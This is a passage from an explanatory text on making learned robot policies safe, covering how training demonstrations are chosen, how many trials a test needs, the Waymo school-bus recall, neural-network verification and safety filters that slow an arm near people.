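| 600 at random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| 600 chosen by DataMIL | 22.5% | 65% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 600 chosen by CUPID | 75% | 65% | 80% | 73.3% |
| 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5% | 75% | 100% | 85.8% |

The choice of recordings made a very large difference here, and most of that difference came simply from scoring them. Also considering overlap raised CUPID's average by 12.5 percentage points on the real robots, but by only about 2 points in tests that transferred demonstrations between two simulators.

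Results on the Square task are further evidence that a demonstration's value depends on the other demonstrations in the training set. In CUPID's tests, removing almost any of the demonstrations made the policy worse, yet a policy trained on only the half that TUCO kept performed better than one trained on the full set.

TUCO's real-robot experiment used only successful runs to calculate the scores. It could therefore find recordings that support success, but it had no failures to trace.

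### Repairing an unsafe behaviour

The bookshelf experiment is the closest of these to the repair that the cup robot's maker needs. The policy had a specific fault with a known cause, and changing the data corrected most of it, though the robot still failed in 4 of 25 runs. The team kept the background white in every test, so the results don't show whether the new policy had become worse with a dark background.

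The maker could adapt CUPID to its own hazard by scoring a run $-1$ whenever the gripper closes on the dummy hand, even if the cup reaches the rack. The maker would have to stage the dangerous situation, because if the fault appeared once in 1,000 ordinary runs, a set of 25 would have a 97.5 per cent chance of containing no example of it. It could then remove the demonstrations with the worst scores, give them less weight, or record better ones, and train the policy again.

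Anyone who removes demonstrations to correct one behaviour would also have to repeat the robot's other tests, because the same demonstrations may have taught it something useful. Those that encouraged it to keep closing the gripper near a hand might also be its best examples of grasping a half-hidden cup. ATHENA addresses part of this problem by ranking each demonstration separately for its own task and for all the others, then multiplying the two results. A demonstration that helps one task but harms the rest therefore gets a low score. But this score is only an estimate, and the robot's average performance over 50 tasks could stay the same while one of them became dangerous.

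Some faults come from missing demonstrations, not harmful ones. If nobody recorded a child's hand near a cup, the scores will still rank all 500 demonstrations, and the lowest-ranked may be good recordings of grasping cups with no hand nearby. Removing them would make the robot clumsier without teaching it to wait. The maker can identify what is missing only by comparing the data with a list of what the robot should be able to handle. CUPID can help choose among new recordings once someone has made them, but Agia and colleagues leave it to future work to turn the scores into instructions for the people who collect data.

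A simpler kind of tracing relies on good records. For every demonstration, the maker can record who made it, when and where, with which robot and software, and any later changes. If the maker then discovers that one operator's gripper was badly calibrated for a week, it can find all the affected recordings without estimating anything. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each file to reveal later alterations, because someone with access to the data could plant examples that make a robot behave dangerously in situations its maker is unlikely to test. Fingerprints won't expose a recording that was harmful from the start, so the maker also needs to control who can contribute data. If the maker buys a base model, it depends on the supplier having kept such records and being willing to share them.

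## How much testing can show

After the cup robot's maker changes the training data and retrains the policy, it has to run the robot to find out whether the change worked. People who think data and measured performance are enough would also accept a good test record in place of a specification. The value of such a record depends first on how many trials it contains.

### What a run of successes proves

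Suppose the robot puts away 29 cups in 30 attempts. That is a success rate of 96.7 per cent, but a much worse robot could have had a lucky day. Statisticians therefore give a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 per cent of experiments. The lower end $p_L$ is the success rate at which 29 or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent:

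$$30\,p_L^{29}(1-p_L) + p_L^{30} = 0.025.$$

The upper end is the success rate at which 29 or fewer successes would be equally unlikely. The interval for the success rate runs from about 83 to 99.9 per cent, so the robot may fail with about one cup in six or with fewer than one in a thousand.

The calculation is simpler if the robot never fails. With a true failure rate of $q$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, of

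$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the robot succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, the maker needs 299 trials without a failure. If the maker plans to allow one failure, it needs 473 trials.

These trials take time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, a set of shared tests for robot policies, ran 180 trials on real robots in 202 minutes, including the time to reset each scene. At that pace, the maker would need:

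| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time with one robot running |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 34 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 5.6 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 56 hours |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% | 234 days, day and night |

A company could easily run the trials in the second row and probably those in the third. Most developers could not run those in the fourth row, especially since they would have to repeat them whenever they retrained the policy.

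### Failures and harms

Generalist reports that GEN-1 succeeds 99 per cent of the time on three tasks. At that rate, a robot that did 500 tasks a day would fail about five times a day. Most of these failures would be harmless, such as leaving a cup in the wrong place. But a robot can also complete its task and still hurt someone, for example by pinching a person's finger before putting the cup on the rack. The maker therefore has to count injuries and near misses separately from failures.

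If the robot fails five times a day and one failure in 1,000 hurts someone, it will injure a person about every 200 days, or once in 100,000 tasks. To show by testing alone that the injury rate is no higher than this, the maker would need the 300,000 trials in the table's last row.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, did the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them

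$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

The calculation assumes that we know nothing about the car except its measured performance. A company can learn faster from minor crashes, which are more common, if it can justify a link between them and deaths. It can also supplement measured performance with evidence about the design, such as a proof that the brakes work whenever a certain sensor detects an obstacle.

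The thousand home robots in the earlier example would complete 300,000 movements in 15 days, but the families who bought them would be the test subjects.

### Telling two policies apart

Developers more often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. This also takes more trials than most people expect. Suppose the old cup policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the new one 90 per cent. The maker wants at most a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting this one, which statisticians call the power of the test. With $\bar p = 0.85$ for the average of the two rates, it needs

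$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1}\right)^2}{(0.9-0.8)^2} \approx 199$$

trials of each policy. With 50 trials each, it would miss the improvement about seven times in ten.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports one of the most careful comparisons so far of robot policies with and without pretraining on many tasks. The team, at Toyota Research Institute, pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned copies of it for single tasks, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on those tasks. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation.

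Every policy got 50 trials per set of conditions on each real task. The person running the robot didn't know which policy was in control, so a preference for one couldn't affect how they set up the scene or scored the result. They placed the objects in the same positions each time by matching the live camera picture to a transparent image of the intended scene. Every policy attempted a scene, in random order, before the operator set up the next one, so any change in the light during the day would affect all the policies about equally.

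Overall, the fine-tuned policies did better than those trained from scratch, and needed a third to a fifth as much data to do equally well. But even with 200 simulated trials per policy, many individual comparisons were inconclusive. Under familiar conditions, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better on three of 16 tasks seen in pretraining and clearly worse on one. When the team changed conditions such as lighting, camera positions and object colours, it was clearly better on ten.

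The policy that was better overall did worse on one task under familiar conditions, turning a cup upside down. It succeeded in only 33.5 per cent of trials, and in 89 of the 200 the robot never left its starting position. Oddly, this didn't happen under the changed conditions. A customer who chose the policy on its overall result alone would not have known about this failure.

The TRI LBM Team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because they use too few trials to detect the effects they report. After its own tests, the team found a programming error that had distorted some of the pretraining data. It checked the effect of the error only in simulation, because repeating the real trials would have cost too much. The study's confidence intervals apply only to the particular networks that the team trained. They don't account for the chance that training again on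 the same data would produce a better or worse policy.

Scoring was another source of error. A second group of people checked about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 per cent of them. That hardly matters when a policy succeeds half the time, but if a maker is trying to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, scoring mistakes could outnumber the failures.

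### When to stop testing

Running a few more trials when a comparison is inconclusive, then testing again, makes a false alarm more likely because each test is another chance to find a difference by luck. Suppose two policies are equally good, and a developer tests for a difference after each fifth of the trials, stopping at the first positive result. If each test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the overall risk is about 14 per cent.

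*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that lets developers check the results after each pair of trials, one with each policy. The developers first choose the maximum number of trials they will run and the total risk of a false alarm they will accept, for example 50 trials per policy and 5 per cent. The method spreads this risk evenly, so in this example each pair of trials may add 0.1 percentage points. Before testing starts, a computer works out which tallies of successes are lopsided enough to justify stopping without exceeding the risk allowed up to that point. If the tally never gets that lopsided, the test ends without a verdict.

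| Comparison on real robots | Success rates after all trials | Trials per policy or condition until a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, short or long training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more or less frequent clutter | 59% and 68% | None after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | None after 100 |

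The method saves a lot of work when the difference is large, since the team had run 50 trials per policy on the towel, but it can't make up for a lack of data. An ordinary test would need about 490 trials of each policy to detect a real difference between 68 and 76 per cent with 80 per cent power.

In the towel experiment, longer training raised the success rate from 56 to 92 per cent but reduced the prediction error on held-out recordings by only 16 per cent. As in the tests by Lin and colleagues, measuring prediction error would have been a poor substitute for running the robot.

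### Shared tests on real robots

Companies that test their own robots choose the tasks, the setting and the number of attempts, so customers can't easily compare the results. Shared tests make comparison easier. In RoboArena, a 2025 project, people at several laboratories compare pairs of policies on tasks they choose themselves, without knowing which policy is which. The organisers combine these judgements into a ranking. The variety of test sites is a strength, but buyers can't learn from a ranking how often even the best policy will fail.

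Chen and colleagues standardised the setting instead. Their equipment fixes the positions of the robot arms, cameras and lights, and developers can connect a policy to it over the internet. Three people score every trial without knowing which policy produced it. The test has 18 tasks, such as hanging mugs, stacking bowls and inserting a charger, spread across three types of robot. Each task is run ten times.

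The best of ten policies, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8 per cent of the 180 trials. Human operators controlling the same robots succeeded every time, so the equipment did not cause the failures. When the team repeated the whole test three times with three of the policies, each policy's overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. Results on some single tasks varied far more, as expected with ten trials per task.

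The testers also saw behaviour that a success rate doesn't measure. One policy, DM0, moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or intervene. In simulation, the same kind of movement would only have lowered its score.

### Testing in simulation

Simulated trials are cheap and injure nobody, but a simulator is useful only if its results match those of real robots. Chen and colleagues also tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks, and they tested ten of these policies on real robots too. Among those ten, π0.5 ranked first in both settings. InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation but second on real robots, while StarVLA-α ranked fourth in simulation and eighth on real robots.

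The rank correlation summarises how well the two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If $d$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks, the average scores give

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{10\,(10^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 70}{990} \approx 0.58.$$

With only ten policies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The real and simulated tasks also differ, so this figure isn't a fair measure of how accurately the simulator reproduces a given task. But it suggests that a maker who chooses a policy by its rank on a simulated leaderboard could easily choose the wrong one.

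Even the same task can give different results in simulation and in reality for trivial reasons. When the TRI LBM Team had a robot turn a mug the right way up, it succeeded more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each attempt after a fixed time, whereas a person decided when to end a real one. When the team applied the same time limit to the real trials, their success rate was about as low as in simulation. The team found no such explanation for the difference in another task, where the robot had to move a kiwi fruit to the centre of the table.

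A newer approach replaces the programmed simulator with a video model, a network that has learned from recordings to predict what the cameras will see after a given movement. The policy chooses a movement, the video model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those. Nobody has to enter the weight and shape of every cup, but each generated image becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up, just as they do in a policy. The model may also be least accurate about accidents. If hardly any of its training recordings show a glass hitting the floor, it may show the glass landing unbroken.

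Developers can check a video model by running several policies both in the model and on real robots, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of failure rates. A high correlation means that the model ranks the policies well, but its failure rates could still be wrong. If the model always produced half as many failures as the real robots, the correlation would be 1, but a manufacturer who trusted its figures would expect only half the failures that customers would get.

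### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

A small number of real trials can correct this kind of error. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the maker runs $n$ real trials and copies each of those scenes in the simulator. It also runs $N$ other simulated trials. With 1 for success and 0 for failure, let $R_i$ be a real result, $S_i$ the simulated result for the same scene, and $S'_j$ the result of one of the other simulated trials. The estimated success rate is

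$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - S_i).$$

The first term is the simulator's estimate and the second is its average error. Suppose the cup robot succeeds in 90 per cent of 5,000 simulated trials. In 60 paired scenes, it succeeds 54 times in simulation and 48 times in reality. The correction is $-6/60$, so the corrected estimate is 80 per cent.

The precision depends on how often the simulator gets an individual scene wrong. Suppose the robot failed in seven scenes where the simulator predicted success, and succeeded in one where it predicted failure. The estimate then has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 10 for the 60 real trials alone. The maker would need about 77 real trials to reach the same precision without the simulator, so the 5,000 simulated trials have saved it about 17 real ones. A more accurate simulator would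 save more, but an inaccurate one could make this estimate worse than using the real trials alone.

The method helps least with rare injuries. If nobody is hurt in the 60 real trials, the maker learns almost nothing about how often the simulator misses an injury. By the $3/n$ rule, the simulator could be missing an injury in up to 5 per cent of trials.

### Searching for failures

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to happen. They choose conditions to vary, such as the lighting, the position of a hand and the wording of the instruction, and run the policy with different combinations. A search program then tries variations of the combinations that gave the worst results. For instance, if the robot closes its gripper slightly late when a hand is partly hidden, the program hides the hand a little more.

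This method needs many trials, which makes it well suited to simulation. The data requirements for the cup robot had 1,024 combinations of object, lighting, clutter, hand and timing. Adding 20 ways to phrase the instruction would make 20,480 combinations, and trying each once on real robots would take about 383 hours at the pace of Chen and colleagues. The maker could run the search in simulation and repeat only the worst cases on a real robot with a dummy hand. It could also include combinations that separate factors that were paired in its training data.

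A search finds failures quickly precisely because its trials aren't typical, so the maker can't use the proportion of failed trials as a failure rate. It has to estimate how common each situation is. Suppose the search shows that the robot fails one time in ten when a child's hand is behind a glass in low sun, and that this situation comes up once in 10,000 cup movements. The rate of such failures is

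$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

The maker would need about 100,000 movements to see one such failure in random trials, but would see about ten in 100 staged trials. Staged trials don't measure how often the situation arises, so the figure of one in 10,000 has to come from another source. If families with small children face this situation ten times as often, their risk is ten times as high, and laboratory testing would not reveal this.

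A search that finds no failures is good evidence only about the features it varied, so it could still miss a failure that happens when a toddler reaches up from below.

### Results apply to the conditions tested

All the calculations so far assume that the trials are an independent, random sample of the conditions the robot will meet. Snyder and colleagues state this assumption, and their spill test shows why it matters. The same policy cleaned up a spill in 80 per cent of trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, but in 28 per cent with a checked towel and a tall cyan mug. Both figures are accurate, but neither is the success rate for towels and mugs in general.

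The same happened on a larger scale in RoboDojo's simulator. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the policy with the best overall results, scored 21.98 out of 100 on one group of tasks in standard scenes. When the testers varied the lighting, backgrounds and objects and added clutter, its score fell to 1.57. A success rate also depends on how hard the testers make the task. π0 succeeded in 94.2 per cent of LIBERO's standard tests but only 1.5 per cent of RoboDojo's simulated ones. The TRI LBM Team designed its tasks to be hard enough to produce success rates of around 50 per cent, because differences between policies are easiest to see there.

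Repeated trials in one place can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the cup robot's maker runs 30 trials in each of ten kitchens. If the robot tends to do well in some kitchens and badly in others, the second trial in a kitchen adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this similarity with a number $r$ between 0 and 1. With $m$ trials in each kitchen, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision is

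$$\frac{\text{total trials}}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.2, the 300 trials give about as much information as $300/6.8 \approx 44$ independent trials. An $r$ of 0.2 is plausible, since Lin and colleagues found that success at pouring water varied widely between places. The maker would learn more from three trials in each of 100 kitchens, though this would take much longer to arrange.

Conditions can also change over time, as cups chip, children grow, and cameras get dirty. Agia distinguishes capability, which a robot can demonstrate in a test, from reliability, which it has to maintain through the open-ended variety of daily use.

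### Driverless cars and school buses

Driverless cars have been in public use longer than home robots, and their makers have to report safety defects to regulators. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. American drivers usually have to wait while a school bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, since children may be crossing.

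*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains how the fault arose. The software already had features that kept a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These did not cause the fault until a release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

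Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The filing doesn't describe the earlier tests, but they evidently didn't prevent the release. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo found this case by monitoring cars on the road. In October, its engineers investigated an increase in such events and found the cause.

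Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. If all 3,067 cars drove every day in that period, each car would have averaged one citation every 13,000 days. Police don't see every violation, so violations were more frequent than citations. Even so, a test fleet of 100 cars might have driven ordinary routes for about 130 days before getting one citation. Testers could have found the fault much sooner by staging a test with a school bus, if they had recreated the circumstances in which the software treated the car as blocking the bus.

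Good average performance didn't rule out the fault either. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This could be true even if the cars illegally pass school buses, because most of their miles don't involve one.

According to the filing, Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus, and it improves the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways. Waymo reports that the update passed validation, but the filing doesn't include the number of trials or any measured failure rate from before or after the update.

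The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the district complained that five had happened after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November about software updates. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November.

That can't explain the incidents that followed in January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This time the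 car had stopped correctly and the assistant made the mistake, so a test of the driving software alone would not have revealed it. Another incident in Austin followed two days later, and the agency is still investigating.

Waymo has since reported other faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) concerns cars that might drive at speed into motorway construction zones. One cause given in the July report is that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo had corrected a similar fault with school buses eight months earlier, but that repair applied only to school buses.

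## What can be proved or enforced around a learned policy

The cup robot's maker would need about 300,000 trials to show by testing alone that the robot injures someone no more than once in 100,000 tasks. The maker could avoid much of this testing if it could prove something about the robot, or add a safeguard that works whatever the policy does. Engineers could then specify what surrounds the policy without having to specify the policy itself.

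### Proving a property for every input

A test checks one input at a time, whereas neural-network verification checks a whole region of inputs. An engineer states the region and the outputs that would be unsafe. A program then looks for an input in the region that produces an unsafe output. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the question for a network $\mathcal{N}$ as

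$$\exists x: \; P(x) \land Q(\mathcal{N}(x)),$$

where $P$ means that the input lies in the region and $Q$ means that the output is unsafe. If the program proves that no such $x$ exists, the network is safe for every input in the region, including those that nobody has tested.

One way to prove this is to pass bounds through the network layer by layer. Suppose a tiny network sets the speed $v$ of the cup robot's arm, in metres per second. Its inputs are the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle, in metres, and a number $z$ between −1 and 1 from a much larger network. It has two neurons:

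$$n_1 = \max(0,\, d + 0.1z), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\, d - 0.1z), \qquad v = 0.5\,n_1 + 0.5\,n_2.$$

The engineer wants to prove that $v$ never exceeds 0.35 when $d$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, whatever the value of $z$.

1. In this region, $d + 0.1z$ and $d - 0.1z$ both lie between 0 and 0.4.
2. Each neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. The speed therefore lies between 0 and 0.4.

This doesn't prove the limit of 0.35. The bound is too loose because both neurons could reach 0.4 together only if $z$ were 1 and −1 at the same time. The program can tighten it by splitting the region in two. For $z$ between 0 and 1, $n_1$ is at most 0.4 and $n_2$ at most 0.3, so

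$$v \le 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.35.$$

The other half gives the same bound by symmetry, which completes the proof. (The highest speed the network can actually produce is 0.3.)

The bounds get looser with every layer, so the program has to split the region more often in a bigger network. Each neuron of this type is either active or stuck at zero, so a network with 64 of them has up to $2^{64}$ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Good programs rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. According to Corsi and colleagues, existing tools can handle only relatively small networks, far smaller than a vision-language-action model.

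Engineers also can't easily state the region when the input is a camera image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. An engineer could define a region as every image whose pixels differ by at most 2 per cent from those of a recorded image, but moving a hand by a centimetre could change some pixels far more than that. The useful region would be every image that shows a hand near the gripper, and defining it brings back the grounding problem. Even for regions that engineers can state, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists certified robustness over a robot's whole sequence of movements as an open problem.

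### Verifying a small safety module

Corsi and colleagues avoid both problems by dividing the policy in two. A large controller processes the camera images and the instruction, and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module combines this list with readings from simple sensors, such as distances measured by laser, and chooses the action. The module has two layers of 32 neurons. In one version, it receives 11 distances and 12 numbers from the controller and chooses among three actions. That version has about 1,900 adjustable numbers, compared with 5 billion in π0.7.

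The team verifies only the module. Each requirement forbids certain actions, such as driving forward, when the sensor readings lie in a certain region, and it must hold for every list the controller could send. Even if the controller mistakes a person for a coat stand, the module can't choose a forbidden action in a region where the proof holds.

The module doesn't meet its requirements everywhere, so the verification program marks the part of the input region where it can certify them. Outside that part, a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces any unsafe one. In simulation, the results were:

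| Task | Region certified | Time to verify | Runs with a violation, no shield | Success, no shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around a flat test arena | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor driving, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor driving, vision-language-action controller | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
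| Outdoor walking | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, no robot broke a requirement. In the third row, the shield changed only about 1 per cent of the actions, but success fell by 12 percentage points.

The team also ran a physical robot 18 times with the shield and recorded no collisions, compared with a collision rate of 27.8 per cent without it. Eighteen runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15 per cent, so confidence in the robot has to come mainly from the proof.

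That proof is weaker than it may sound. In most of the simulations, Corsi and colleagues aimed for 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region was wrongly certified. This is a share of the possible inputs, and the robot may encounter some inputs much more often than others. Their bound on the rate of violations is

$$\beta \le \rho\, \bar d\, \mu,$$

where $\rho$ is the wrongly certified share, $\mu$ is the size of the certified region, and $\bar d$ measures how much more often the robot meets its commonest inputs than it would if it met all inputs equally often. With $\rho = 0.005$, $\mu = 0.789$ and $\bar d = 50$, the bound allows a violation in one step out of five. This worst case is unlikely, but a robot that works close to people would spend much of its time in a small part of the region.

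The proof also takes the sensor readings as given. The indoor robot has 11 laser beams spread over 180 degrees, so neighbouring beams are 18 degrees apart. At 1 metre, the gaps between beams are about 31 cm, wide enough for a child's arm.

The robots in these experiments only moved from place to place. A cup robot has to touch things, and a distance sensor can't tell a cup from a hand. Corsi and colleagues exclude requirements that depend on telling objects apart, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

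### Slowing down near a person

A safety filter works without any proof about the policy. The policy proposes an action, and the filter changes it if it would break a stated limit. One common design uses a control barrier function, $h$, which measures the safety margin. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from a person. Then

$$h = \text{distance} - 0.3,$$

and the robot is within its limit as long as $h$ is at least zero. A filter that acted only when $h$ reached zero would be too late, because the arm can't stop instantly. The barrier condition therefore restricts how fast the margin can shrink:

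$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of the margin, and $\alpha$ is a constant that engineers choose. If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot h = -v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha$ at 2 per second, the robot may approach at 1.0 metre per second from a distance of 0.8 metres, at 0.2 metres per second from 0.4 metres, and not at all from 0.3 metres. Even if the robot always moves at the highest permitted speed, the margin never reaches zero, because after $t$ seconds it is $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$.

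The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

If the policy proposes moving towards the person at 0.6 metres per second from 0.4 metres away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2 metres per second. It doesn't alter movements that maintain or increase the distance.

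The condition is only as good as the model of the robot and its surroundings. At the highest permitted speed, the arm has to brake at a rate of $\alpha v$, which is 2 metres per second squared when it moves at 1 metre per second. An arm with weaker brakes needs a smaller $\alpha$. If a child reaches towards the arm at 1.5 metres per second from 0.8 metres away, the condition requires

$$v \le 2 \times 0.5 - 1.5 = -0.5,$$

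so the arm must retreat at 0.5 metres per second or more. It may have no room to do this, especially if there is a wall behind it.

If the sensor overestimates every distance by 10 cm, the robot can come within 20 cm of the person while the filter calculates that it has kept to the 0.3-metre limit. Engineers can allow for a known error by increasing the limit, but that does not help if the sensor misses the person completely, because the filter then has no distance to check.

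### A filter for a vision-language-action model

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a filter of this kind to π0.5. The filter must stop the robot from hitting a milk carton but let it touch the bowl it has to pick up, so it needs to know which objects are obstacles:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the most critical obstacle.
2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the camera image.
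3. Depth cameras supply points on its surface, and a program fits an ellipsoid around them.
4. The filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from another one around the gripper.

The filter itself takes about a third of a millisecond per step, which is less than 2 per cent of the control cycle. Hu and colleagues tested it in 1,600 simulated runs, with household objects placed near the target or in the robot's path. They did this once with the gripper free to turn and once with it only moving from place to place:

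| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with filter |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, gripper can turn | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task completed, gripper can turn | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| No collision, gripper can't turn | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Task completed, gripper can't turn | 50.9% | 68.1% |

The filter made the robot safer and more successful, partly because without it the robot often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the object it needed.

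Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper would never hit the obstacle, but the robot still hit something in 31 per cent of runs when the gripper could turn. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it, and they attribute the remaining collisions mainly to errors in perception. To remove stray measurements, their program discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which could also remove real parts of the obstacle, such as a mug's handle. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something. The method guards against one obstacle at a time, and Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work.

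Sometimes none of the policy's proposed actions is safe. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), who work for a Chinese robotics company, give the robot a fixed series of fallbacks. It first tries to stop safely. If that fails, it reverses to a recent position where it had a safe action, then looks for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take control. They want developers to report how often a robot uses each fallback, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping isn't much use.

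In one design, a learned model predicts the risk of several possible actions and ranks them, while a separate shield rejects any action that breaks a fixed constraint. A bad prediction can therefore make the robot clumsy, but it can't make the shield accept a forbidden action. In simulation, the complete system missed 14 per cent of collisions, compared with 21 per cent for a simpler version, so relying on those predictions alone would be dangerous. The shield also needs an accurate model of the particular robot, including its shape and stopping distance, and an unmodelled load could invalidate that model.

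### Filters change which data the robot needs

When a filter moves the arm around an obstacle, the arm may reach a position that no demonstration showed. Hu and colleagues saw this when their filter lifted the gripper higher than usual for the training data. The policy then sometimes behaved erratically and failed to resume its task. On the longest tasks, with the gripper free to turn, success fell from 54.3 per cent without the filter to 46.3 per cent with it.

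Huang and colleagues tried to solve this problem by changing the demonstrations. A real robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in its direct path. For each task, they started with 50 ordinary demonstrations and added 150 more of one of three kinds. Some were also ordinary, some took varied routes with nothing in the way, and some went over or around an obstacle. They then counted the runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision, with 20 runs per result:

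| Added demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied routes, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Routes around obstacles, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

When trained on ordinary data and run without the filter, π0.5 closed the drawer in 45 per cent of runs but hit the obstacle in every run. Adding the filter prevented all the collisions but reduced the drawer-closing rate to 5 per cent. The robot needed both the filter and the varied demonstrations to be safe and useful.

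Operators could record the varied routes without knowing what the obstacle would be. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined 100 demonstrations of moving the sponge around obstacles with 100 ordinary demonstrations of closing the drawer, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65 per cent of runs.

None of the 240 filtered runs in the table had a collision. This is far better than the filter's record in simulation, although Huang and colleagues built their filter in the same way. Their scenes were probably easier, with one obvious obstacle whose type, size and position matched those used during data collection. By the $3/n$ rule, 240 runs without a collision are also consistent with a collision rate of up to about 1.2 per cent.

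A maker that adds a filter therefore has to revise its data requirements. If the cup robot's filter pushes the arm upwards whenever a hand comes near, the maker needs demonstrations that start from those higher positions. DAgger could supply them, because an expert could correct the policy in the situations the filter creates, and the filter would make it less dangerous to run an imperfect policy. Changing the filter, for example by increasing $\alpha$, would change these situations, so the maker would have to test the whole robot again.

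### Failure detectors

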